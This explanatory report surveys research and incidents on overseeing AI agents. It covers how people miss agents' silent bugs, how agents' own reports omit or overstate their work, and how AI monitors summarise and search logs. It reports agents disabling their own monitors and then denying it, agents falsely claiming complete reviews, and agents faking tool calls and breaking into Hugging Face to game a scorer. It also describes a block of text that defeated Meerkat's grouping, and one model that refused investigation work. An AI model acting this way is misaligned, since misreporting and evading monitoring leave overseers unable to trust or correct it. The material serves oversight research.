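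Participants fixed the silent bug in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round. They then saw how their solutions had actually performed, and fixed it in 18 of 35 tasks in the second round. The improvement could have come from that feedback or from practice, because every group received the feedback. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task.

Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the bug. They were almost as confident when they missed a bug as when they fixed one, and the feedback didn't change this. Asking overseers whether they are sure would therefore reveal little. The time they spent was a better guide. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the bug and 5.8 minutes on the others, although part of the difference must be the time needed to repair a bug after finding it.

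Participants who found the bug also spent a larger share of the time not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking. A manager who measured oversight by counting clicks and keystrokes would miss this. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent bugs, and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed a silent bug in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with failed tests, and in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These samples are small, and Dissanayake and colleagues found no overall difference between silent bugs that came before a visible failure and those that came after one. If the short-lived effect is real, planted errors could keep overseers alert, but only if they came often.

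The agent's code was wrong in four of the six tasks, a far higher rate than most overseers would expect. Given the prevalence effect described earlier, the same programmers would probably catch fewer silent bugs in daily work.

### Redesigning the record

If people skim because the record is long and badly organised, a better display should help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, which reports three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser. Its trace describes each step in words, with screenshots alongside.

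In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with the existing display. They could change the plan or take over the browser, but many results were still wrong, including 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of those attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Another participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the basket contained only two.

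The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks. Participants decided whether the agent's answer was right and could always open the full trace.

| Summary | Correct judgements when the agent was wrong | Correct judgements when the agent was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Short explanation with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
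| Checklist of requirements, with the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes that mistake more likely, because a sensible sequence of steps can still contain a misread price. The checklist directs attention to whether the answer meets each requirement, and its list of assumptions shows choices the user never made, such as treating the family as living outside the state. But each summary was tested on a different set of only three tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

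For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full trace, so that clicking a requirement opened the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original one. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the old one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that they accepted two more right answers with the new one.

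The new interface did save time for participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer, who took an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. Participants were also more confident with it. Confidence rose most among those who accepted a wrong answer, from an average of 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The size of that increase is very uncertain because there were only 11 such cases for each interface.

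Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks beside the requirements may be partly to blame. They wrote the checklists by hand but followed the agent's trace, so they ticked any requirement the trace described as met, even when it wasn't. The interface made the evidence easier to find, which encourages checking in the economic models, but it also put a verdict beside the evidence, which can discourage checking. The study didn't include a version without the ticks, which would help to separate the two effects.

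### When the person gets involved

A display of finished work can help someone find a mistake only after the agent has made it. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined oversight during the task. Its 48 participants supervised agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and how closely they involved the person.

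The strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected whether they corrected the ones they saw. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people didn't become correspondingly better at stopping those that remained. This fits the high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code. Reviewing a plan may prevent problematic actions by settling what the agent should do, without making people better at judging its later actions.

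According to interviews and comments, whether participants stepped in depended partly on whether they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement. A stop button alone was not enough. Approval prompts flag every command as such a moment, so after the first few dozen, developers learn very little from the flag.

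## Agents that report on their own work

When a coding agent finishes a task, it usually writes a message describing what it did, and developers often read nothing else about the work. The message filters what the developer sees, and the agent being supervised chooses what to include.

An agent's report on its own work can mislead by leaving something out, making a false claim, or claiming more than the evidence supports. Suppose an agent edits a payment program, runs 10 of its 40 tests and deletes an old database. If it writes "I ran all 40 tests", an overseer can find the error by checking the log. If it writes "Payments now work", that may be true, but ten passing tests don't establish it, and the overseer can ask for more evidence. If the agent doesn't mention the deletion, the overseer has no statement about it to check.

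### How much a report leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured omission in SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls, or individual actions. A language model split each final report into separate claims, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action in the log. They then calculated

omission = 1 − (actions matched by at least one claim ÷ all actions in the log)

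The average was 0.906, which is the source of the figure of one action in eleven mentioned earlier.

Much of that figure is due to the reports being short. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Even if each claim matched a different action, omission would be 0.93. The measure also gives every action equal weight. A report that described 58 of 59 actions but left out the deletion of a database would score 0.02. A one-line report that mentioned only the deletion would be far more useful to an overseer, but it would score 0.98.

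A short summary has to leave out most of an agent's actions, but it should include any that would change the overseer's decision. In SWE-chat, 0.3% of actions matched a list of irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. That is about one for every five sessions, so reports could mention them all and still be brief.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested how much of the log a language model could recover from the report alone. The model listed the types of action each report implied, such as reading a file or running a command. Its lists scored 0.20 on average, where 1 means a perfect match with the log. Length affects this score too. A list with four correct actions out of 59, and nothing else, would score 0.13, close to the median of 0.14.

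The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions. An incomplete report was therefore not a sign that the work had gone wrong, and an overseer can't use a report's completeness to decide which logs to open.

### Reports that drift towards the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also converted each stated plan, log and report into a sequence of action types. They measured how much of the report's sequence appeared in the same order in the plan, and how much in the log, then subtracted the second figure from the first. A positive result means the report is closer to the agent's stated plan than to what the agent did.

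Reports didn't generally favour the plan (the median score across 2,327 sessions was zero). But the further an agent's work departed from the plan, the more its report tended to favour the plan (a correlation of 0.55). When agents had abandoned most of the plan, the typical report resembled the plan more than the log.

Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. If every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, any part of the report that matches the plan also matches the log, so the result can't be positive. But the definitions don't require reports to match an abandoned plan better than the log, so that finding is still informative. A developer who finds that the report agrees with the plan has therefore learned little about what the agent did.

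The researchers also tried to measure false claims. They used simple matching rules to check claims against the log, and a language model judged the claims that the rules couldn't settle. Together, the two methods classed 35.3% of claims as unsupported. When the researchers checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand, they agreed with only 56% of them. The model had accepted 37 claims that they rejected, and rejected only 7 that they accepted. They decided that the model was too lenient towards the agents and drew no conclusions from the 35.3% figure, which is probably too low.

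In one hand-checked claim, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files without running them.

### Whether the omissions matter

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, studied agents' failure to mention files they hadn't read. They asked agents built on 12 AI models to review collections of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service. Each collection was small enough for the model to take in at once. The instructions asked the agent to report how it had scoped the review, so an agent that didn't mention unread files was leaving out information it had been asked for, not just being brief.

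Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, even though a file counted as read if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Of the reports on these incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, with about 53% falsely claiming a complete review and about 27% not mentioning the gap.

Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files, and checked whether the reports identified them.

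| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read at least a line of every file | 366 | 32% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 152 | 77% |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58% |

Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because agents admitted gaps more often on a task whose defects were hard to find. But their users knew that the review was incomplete. Agents that falsely claimed their review was complete missed more than half of the defects and gave their users no such warning.

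Reports that mentioned no gap gave the overseer very little information. An overseer who knew these figures would put the chance of an unread file at 68% before reading the report. Reading one that mentioned no gap would lower the chance only to 63%, because 622 of the 988 such reports followed incomplete reviews.

More capable models were no more likely to admit that a review was incomplete. In a further experiment, Smyth and colleagues required some agents to delegate parts of the review to subagents, helper agents that work under the main one. Delegation increased the number of complete reviews. But when reviews with subagents were incomplete, 83% to 100% of the reports were misleading, depending on the model. The main agent may have passed on what its subagents reported without checking it, which Anthropic acknowledges Claude Opus 5 can do.

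These rates don't show how often the behaviour occurs in everyday work. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require long and careful reading, because simpler ones didn't reliably produce it.

### Reports in ordinary work

The best figures for everyday reports come from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They drew a random sample from SWE-chat and compared 435 reports with the logs by hand. Of these, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence, and 57 contained three or more. They did not count a claim as unfaithful just because there was no test.

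Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and reported that it should start normally, but it froze as soon as the user tried it. Another said that a repaired version of a program was running and healthy, but the health check had examined the previous version.

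Both agents had run real checks, and the checks had passed. An overseer who confirmed in the log that a check had run would still have been misled unless they also looked at what the check tested.

Correcting these claims took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user. The agents spent an average of 12.7 minutes on the corrections (median 5.6), not counting the time users spent reading and thinking. The 339 claims include only ones that a user noticed, so claims that are harder to spot are probably under-represented. In a survey for *Babysitting AI Agents*, 73 experienced users judged that the more severe kinds of agent failure were also harder to notice. They were judging described scenarios, and nobody tested whether they would notice the failures in practice.

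Another analysis covered 8,600 real coding sessions, including some from SWE-chat, and found much lower rates because it focused on severe cases. An AI judge looked for conduct that was blatant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live. It found that agents severely overstated their success in 1.8% of sessions and severely weakened reviews or monitoring in 1.9%.

These rates are compatible with the 37% because Yang and colleagues counted any unfaithful claim, even a wrong count of files. The analysts also tuned the judge to avoid false alarms, and they found misleading omissions hard to detect because the judge had to search the whole session for something the agent should have mentioned. The 1.9% is a less certain estimate for other users because almost half of the severe cases of weakened monitoring came from one person's sessions.

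### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its coding agents weakened the systems that monitor them. In the first, on 3 October, an agent disabled automatic alerts to the company's security team, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agent had been told not to send messages while searching the workplace chat, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agent then told the researcher only that it had sent no messages. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received an alert.

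That report omitted the fact the researcher most needed. The second case occurred three days later, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). An agent removed a monitor while copying code from another project, then reported that the work was done and did not mention the removal. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, the agent falsely answered that it had not.

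It is natural for an overseer who doubts an agent's report to ask the agent about it, but the answer comes from the same source. The answer is useful evidence only when the overseer can compare it with a record that the agent didn't write.

OpenAI says it has seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. It suggests the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but admits it has no satisfying explanation. It plans to test whether the models fail to understand why monitoring is important or have a specific tendency to evade it. Clearer instructions might fix a misunderstanding but would do less against a tendency to evade. Meanwhile, Zorz reports that the company has specifically instructed its automatic reviewer of agents' actions to block attempts to disable monitoring. This protection doesn't depend on what the agent says afterwards.

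### Reminders, supplied logs and evidence

Asking agents for an honest report may help, but it isn't reliable. Smyth and colleagues asked agents to describe the scope of their reviews, and most agents whose reviews had gaps still didn't disclose them. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) cites other research in which prompts reduced false reports of success, but its own experiments showed that prompts can backfire.

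Fayyazi and colleagues gave agents simulated tasks in which some actions were forbidden. Some agents took a forbidden action anyway and then asked for permission as if they hadn't yet acted. After a refusal, an agent might report that it had been unable to do the job. When the researchers inserted the true activity log just before such an agent wrote its report, the share of false reports fell only from 80% to 71%, so forgetting can't explain most of them.

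Requiring agents to tie their claims to evidence gave mixed results. With one model, Muse, the share of candid reports after a forbidden action rose from 19% to 45%, but false reports didn't fall significantly. The improvement seems to have come mainly from agents that would otherwise have left the action out of their reports. With another model, gpt-oss, the requirement made reporting worse, as the share of reports that asserted compliance rose from 16% to 42%.

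Preventing the forbidden action worked better than trying to improve the report on it. Fayyazi and colleagues separate the two effects as follows:

share of runs with a misreported violation = share of runs with a violation × share of violations misreported

When signals from inside the model were used to screen each of Muse's proposed actions before it ran, violations fell from 42% of runs to 17%, and the share of violations that the agent misreported fell from 40% to 29%. Together these changes reduced misreported violations from about 17% of runs to 5%. The drop in violations alone would have reduced them to 7%, and the improvement in reporting alone to 12%.

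A checker can also tie claims to evidence after the agent has finished, by comparing the agent's report with the log. Yang and colleagues built one from GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, and gave it their list of the ways claims go wrong. It flagged 87% of the claims the researchers had marked as unfaithful, and 91% of its flags were correct. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it flagged 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. Some of the improvement may come from shared definitions, because the same team wrote the list and marked the claims.

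A checker of this kind starts from the claims in the report, so it can't find what the report leaves out. To find omissions, the overseer needs a separate list of what the report should contain. Such a list was easy to produce in the file reviews, where ordinary software compared the files the agent had to review with those it had seen. A display could show the resulting count next to the agent's own report.

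Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest another check, which would flag any claim of success that no action in the log had verified. For example, it would flag "All tests pass" if the agent had never run the tests. But the misleading health and plugin reports show that software would also have to establish that a test covered the right thing.

### Training on what overseers read

Developers can also try to train models to report honestly. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI traced false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. The company then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. In the file reviews, the newer GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The training clearly didn't solve the problem. It may have helped, but nobody tested the same models without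 it, so its effect is unknown.

Training can also make an overseer's evidence less reliable. Fayyazi and colleagues cite earlier research in which training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning made that reasoning less revealing. An overseer who had only the written reasoning could then think a problem had shrunk when it had only become harder to see.

If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as skipping a required test, the model can avoid the penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it. The penalty depends only on the text, so it favours both equally, but a model that takes the shortcut also keeps any advantage it brings.

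The same problem can arise with any channel that overseers watch and developers also train on. If a grader sees only the final report and gives a lower score to one that admits a gap, training will favour reports without admissions, whether or not the work improves. A grader that rewards claims of success is just as easy to exploit. Yang and colleagues cite a model that was trained to predict the results of agents' actions and learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. An AI judge gave it higher scores, but its predictions became no more accurate.

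Developers can avoid grading a model's private reasoning, but they can hardly avoid training on reports, which are part of what users see and rate. They can reduce the damage by having the grader compare each report with the log. An agent then gains nothing by omitting a logged action that the grader notices. It could still gain by omitting actions that the grader overlooks, so developers also need checks that aren't used in training, such as random audits of reports against logs.

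The agent must also be unable to alter the log. Smyth and colleagues describe how METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. Some of the agents expected the scoring system to inspect the records of their actions and tested ways to tamper with those records. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 records contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

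## Logs read and summarised by other AI models

An overseer who doesn't want to rely on an agent's own report can have a different model read the log. That model, rather than the agent, selects what to report. Anthropic has used such models to look for misuse of its products, and outside investigators used them in August 2026 to reconstruct an attack by OpenAI's agents.

### Harm that no single log shows

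In October 2024 Anthropic released a feature that lets its Claude models operate a computer. Suppose a user asks Claude to open a web page and click a button. The user may be testing a website, or may run a click farm, which defrauds advertisers by faking interest in their adverts. If both kinds of user word their requests in the same way, then

chance that a tester sends this request = chance that a click farm sends this request

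and reading the request leaves the odds between them where they were, however good the reader is. The difference lies in the combination. A tester might click 200 buttons on one site, while a click farm clicks one advert on each of 200 sites. A monitor that scores each request separately and adds up the scores would give both users the same total.

Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe Anthropic's solution, which works in three stages:

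1. A model summarises each interaction. An interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process), including images, and the summary takes up a few hundred. It records what the user wanted and what happened as a result.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report rates the potential harm and cites typical interactions.
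3. Staff read the reports with worrying ratings. If they agree that a user may be breaking the rules, they open the cited interactions and a random sample of interactions.

The random sample is useful because the model chooses which interactions to cite, and it may choose ones that fit its conclusion.

The method can also find harms that nobody listed in advance. Anthropic gave the model a list of known harms and also told it to flag anything else plainly harmful. The model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list didn't explicitly cover.

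To test the first stage, members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the original interactions. Including those with minor flaws, they judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough to assess harm. Sumers and colleagues don't say how many summaries the team checked. At 96% accuracy, a report on 300 interactions would draw on about 12 inaccurate summaries. The errors would hardly matter for detecting a click farm, since the pattern would still appear in the other 288, but an inaccurate summary could hide a single request that was harmful by itself.

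The completeness rating is also limited, because the raters judged only whether a summary contained everything important in one interaction. When a user asks Claude to click a button, the website's address may seem a minor detail, but the addresses distinguish a click farm from a tester. The first-stage model has to decide what to keep before anyone knows what the second stage will need.

Sumers and colleagues call the overall reports highly reliable but give no figures. Staff opened the original interactions only after a report had made them suspicious, so they could discover false alarms, but not harmful users whose reports looked innocent. Apart from people testing the system, the worst misuse they found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces, but the reports may have missed worse misuse. A random audit of users with clean reports would help to settle this, but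 staff would have to read conversations nobody had reason to suspect, and Anthropic was reluctant to do that for privacy reasons.

### An outside test of the method

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested hierarchical summarisation on CUAHarm, a collection of tasks that includes 52 harmful computer jobs, such as disabling a firewall or finding private login keys. Nine models attempted the jobs, and four models acted as monitors. On average, the monitors caught 77% of the harmful jobs. Summarising the agent's steps first and then judging the summaries improved detection by up to 13%, or about five to seven more of the 52 jobs, depending on whether the 13% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points.

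The test included only harmful jobs, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the method would raise. A monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Each job also fits into one log, so the test leaves out harms like click fraud, which Anthropic designed the method to catch.

The monitors tested on CUAHarm did better when they received the user's instruction and the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. With the actions alone, the published detection rates average about 65%. Anthropic, however, found that Claude Code's classifier did worse when it received the agent's messages. A likely explanation is that CUAHarm's instructions often state the harmful aim openly, for instance by asking the agent to copy files stealthily, and the agent has no reason to disguise it. Claude Code's classifier already receives the user's words, and has to catch agents that go beyond what the user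 asked.

### Searching many logs together

*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2026) studies harm that people or agents spread over several logs. In its main example, one request is for a script that encrypts every file on a computer and saves the key, and a separate request is for a web page that demands a bitcoin payment from someone whose files are encrypted. Each request could pass as ordinary work, but the script and the web page together make ransomware.

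The Meerkat system first groups logs with similar content. An agent then compares the groups, opens the suspicious ones, and looks for sets of logs that together break a rule written in plain language. It scores each log on how likely it is to belong to such a set.

In the hardest tests, six logs in a collection of 600 together formed an attack. The researchers measured average precision, the typical share of opened logs that are harmful when a reviewer starts with the most suspicious and works down. Random order would give about 0.01. On biological misuse, a monitor that read one log at a time scored close to zero, while Meerkat scored 0.14 with the model Qwen3.5. A reviewer who followed Meerkat's order would open roughly seven logs for each harmful one, compared with a hundred in random order.

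All the methods did worse on misuse as the collections grew. More reasoning helped, at least in one hard case that the researchers ran repeatedly with GPT-5.4. One run in ten ranked the logs better than chance at the lowest reasoning setting, compared with five in ten at the highest, which used 13 times as many tokens. Most runs either clearly succeeded or clearly failed, and an overseer who runs the search only once cannot tell which.

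Meerkat also found real misconduct. With Claude Opus 4.6 as its agent, it examined 364 logs from the system that led the public ranking on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of coding agents, and found that the system's developers had supplied files containing the answers to some tasks. Replacing the affected results with those of the next-best entry using the same model would lower the system's score from 81.8% to 71.7% and move it to fourteenth place. On CyBench, a set of hacking challenges, Meerkat found 16 runs in which agents had cheated, about four times as many as earlier audits had found.

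However, an attacker who knows how the grouping works can defeat it. Stein and colleagues added a 250-token block to each harmful log to scatter the logs across unrelated groups. Meerkat's average precision on ten cyber misuse cases then fell from 0.10 to 0.01, which is no better than random order.

Anthropic's 2025 system had to compress each interaction because a model could take in only one at a time. A 2026 agent can search hundreds of logs and go back to the originals, but newer models also produce much more to read.

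### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Its developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but they shared a store of software packages, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in its folder names. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July.

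The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed that a model would read their logs and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to deceive it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up such a check. About 700 of the agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, mainly for clues about how the scoring worked. On 11 July one agent ran its own code on the platform's servers, and others moved further into its systems from there. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

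### Six days on site

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, the independent evaluator. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, joined them as a contractor. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which the investigators estimate was worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

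For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which are logs that also contain the agents' private reasoning. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators traced only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

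After a random sample exposed a large gap in the original selection of transcripts, OpenAI collected 1,196 transcripts with a simple text search for the board's location. With the combined set of about 1,300, the investigators traced 99 of 100 random messages to a likely author. The extra transcripts also changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that agents had faked some of the tool calls in their own transcripts.

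Some evidence remained out of reach:

- They couldn't question the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.
- They could request data, but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- Agents had exchanged some messages in other places, and most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity.
- The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so the investigators had to estimate it. In tests, half of their estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours off.

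### A thousand pages of analysis

The 1,300 transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed more than 30 working years to read them all. Wijk and colleagues therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading.

The investigators ran twelve sweeps through the full set. In each sweep, Sol looked for one kind of behaviour, such as tampering with transcripts or trying to warn a human, and rated every example from 1 to 5. Another agent read the top-rated examples and a random selection of others, searched some of the transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read many board messages themselves, along with parts of transcripts, most of which the agents had picked out.

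The agents that read the transcripts produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was too much for people to read. The investigators didn't have time to absorb much of the final output from three of the twelve sweeps, including the one on how agents evaded security checks.

Spot checks were hard because a single message or line of reasoning made little sense without its context. The agents' reports were also hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. Wijk and colleagues caught several errors, some of them late. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The search that produced the earlier figure of 96 transcripts with faked tool calls missed others, including the transcript of the agent that had started the message board.

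Other errors were in judgement. One of the attacking agents had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under the harmless-sounding label "isolated diagnostics". The Sol agent that described this episode didn't make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second Sol agent to review the case, it suggested that the first agent may have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the submission. The investigators found that Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

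This weakness affects some of their conclusions more than others. A plain text search supports the count of 1,200 agents, but the figure of 700 attackers depends on Sol's classification. Sol's classification is also the basis for the finding that agents often planned to evade automatic checks but very rarely thought about hiding from people. A model biased in the agents' favour would tend to produce this reassuring finding whether or not it was true. OpenAI's own researchers had the same impression, which offers some support, but Wijk and colleagues say their scans could have missed stronger cases.

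They expect that the investigation as a whole contains further errors and that Sol's biases influenced their impressions. They might not have noticed if Sol had lied. They are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. They think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

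Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called it a "slop-vestigation". He pointed out that the agents doing the analysis were about as capable as the ones they were investigating. Sloan notes in *digital pantograph* that a model answers the questions it is given, while a person who reads the documents also thinks of new ones. The first sweep for deception, for example, missed the faked tool calls, and the investigators added a sweep for tampering only after follow-up work had found some.

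### Whether a model under-reports its own family

About 5% of the agents in the incident themselves ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest ran on another OpenAI model. If Sol played down the misconduct of related models, people who relied on its reading of the logs would underestimate the problem.

A test from September 2026 is also relevant, though its logs come from a different incident. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published by collusion.wiki, describes about 18,000 posts on a little-used German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents shared answers to timed web-search tasks and ways around their internet access restrictions. The people who found the posts published their findings and the data, and they believe these agents were probably a separate group from the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

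*How good are slop-vestigators?* (2026) measured how much of that human report AI investigators could reproduce. The researchers picked 38 findings that the data could support. They then gave twelve models the logs and asked each to work out what had happened and write a report of up to 3,000 words, with a limit of ten minutes, thirty minutes or two hours. Claude Fable 5.1 graded the results, with 70% of the score for coverage of the findings and 30% for the quality of the opening summary.

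| Model | Developer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 45.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 45.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 38.4% |

More time generally helped. Sol's score rose from 29% with ten minutes to 48.6% with two hours, although Astra did worse with two hours than with thirty minutes. Some of Astra's low score came from its choice of what to report. When the researchers allowed it 5,000 words, it covered 6 percentage points more of the findings. The grading was also strict, giving no credit for a finding that a report only half covered. Even so, an overseer who read only the best of these reports would have missed much of what the human investigators considered important.

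The test also didn't measure whether the models could notice that evidence was missing and ask for more, because they received a fixed set of logs. Doing this proved crucial in the Hugging Face investigation, and the researchers suspect that current models aren't good at it.

To test whether models protected their own developer, the researchers made a second version of the logs, changing "OpenAI" and "GPT" to "Anthropic" and "Claude" and replacing the agents' Microsoft internet addresses with Amazon ones. They then compared scores between the two versions on six findings about where the agents came from and how the company responded. A model that protected only its own developer should do worse on the original logs than on the altered ones.

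Sol scored 15% on these findings with the original names and 24% with Anthropic's. Loyalty would produce a difference in this direction, but the researchers found no statistically significant bias towards a model's own developer. OpenAI's models as a group scored about the same on both versions. They scored much lower than other companies' models on both because they often recognised a group of AI agents but didn't suggest that an AI company was running it internally.

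One explanation is that OpenAI's models are more cautious about claims they can't prove. They may also avoid blaming any AI company, which would make them poor investigators but not biased towards OpenAI. Or they may have recognised the agents' writing style, which stayed the same when the names were changed, and kept quiet in both versions. The researchers consider such selective concealment unlikely, and put the chance of a cover-up at around 5%. But they find it odd that OpenAI's best models didn't raise a possibility that weaker models, such as Claude Sonnet 5, did. Having a model paraphrase every post would disguise the writing style, but the researchers judged this expensive and hard to do well.

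The marks are somewhat uncertain because the grader, Fable 5.1, is an Anthropic model and was marking accusations against its own developer in the altered version. The researchers mostly agreed with its marks on the 30 findings they checked, but they had seen those marks before making their own. The six findings also don't cover the kind of leniency that worried Wijk and colleagues, since Sol could name the responsible company correctly and still describe a malicious act as harmless.

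An investigator could reduce the risk by giving the logs to another company's model, but that model might not do the work. Fable 5.1 refused every request to investigate the wiki logs, and Opus 5 handed the work to the weaker Opus 4.8 partway through each of its three two-hour runs.

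## OpenAI's layered monitoring of its own agents

Investigators read the logs of the Hugging Face break-in weeks after the attack ended. OpenAI also monitors its agents' everyday work inside the company, where an alert can reach staff in time to act. It described one such system in March 2026 and a larger, layered one in October.

### One monitor that read everything

The March system used the model GPT-5.4 Thinking to read coding agents' finished conversations. The monitor received everything each agent had seen and done, including its private reasoning, and covered about 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the monitor assigned each conversation a category and severity level within 30 minutes of its end and alerted staff to the more serious ones.

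Over five months, the system checked tens of millions of coding sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety and security teams. Many of these came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke bad behaviour. No real session triggered the highest alert level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious problems such as an agent scheming against its developers.

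A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for people to read each one carefully. The monitor's false-alarm rate must also have been very low. Even if it had checked only ten million sessions and every alert had been false, it would have wrongly flagged just one session in 10,000. A high alert threshold could explain this low rate, but it would also cause the monitor to miss more. The monitor raised no top-severity alerts, which shows that it detected no scheming, though it could have missed some.

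As evidence that its monitor missed little, OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged everything employees had reported independently. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research group GovAI, objects that this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. A model may also be lenient when it monitors agents built on that same model. OpenAI partly addressed this by having several monitors, including some older models, check the same sessions.

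### From an agent's action to a responder

By August 2026 OpenAI was adding classifiers that read its models' internal activity and automated investigators that work in several stages. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, it had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes the resulting system, which has four automated layers followed by people.

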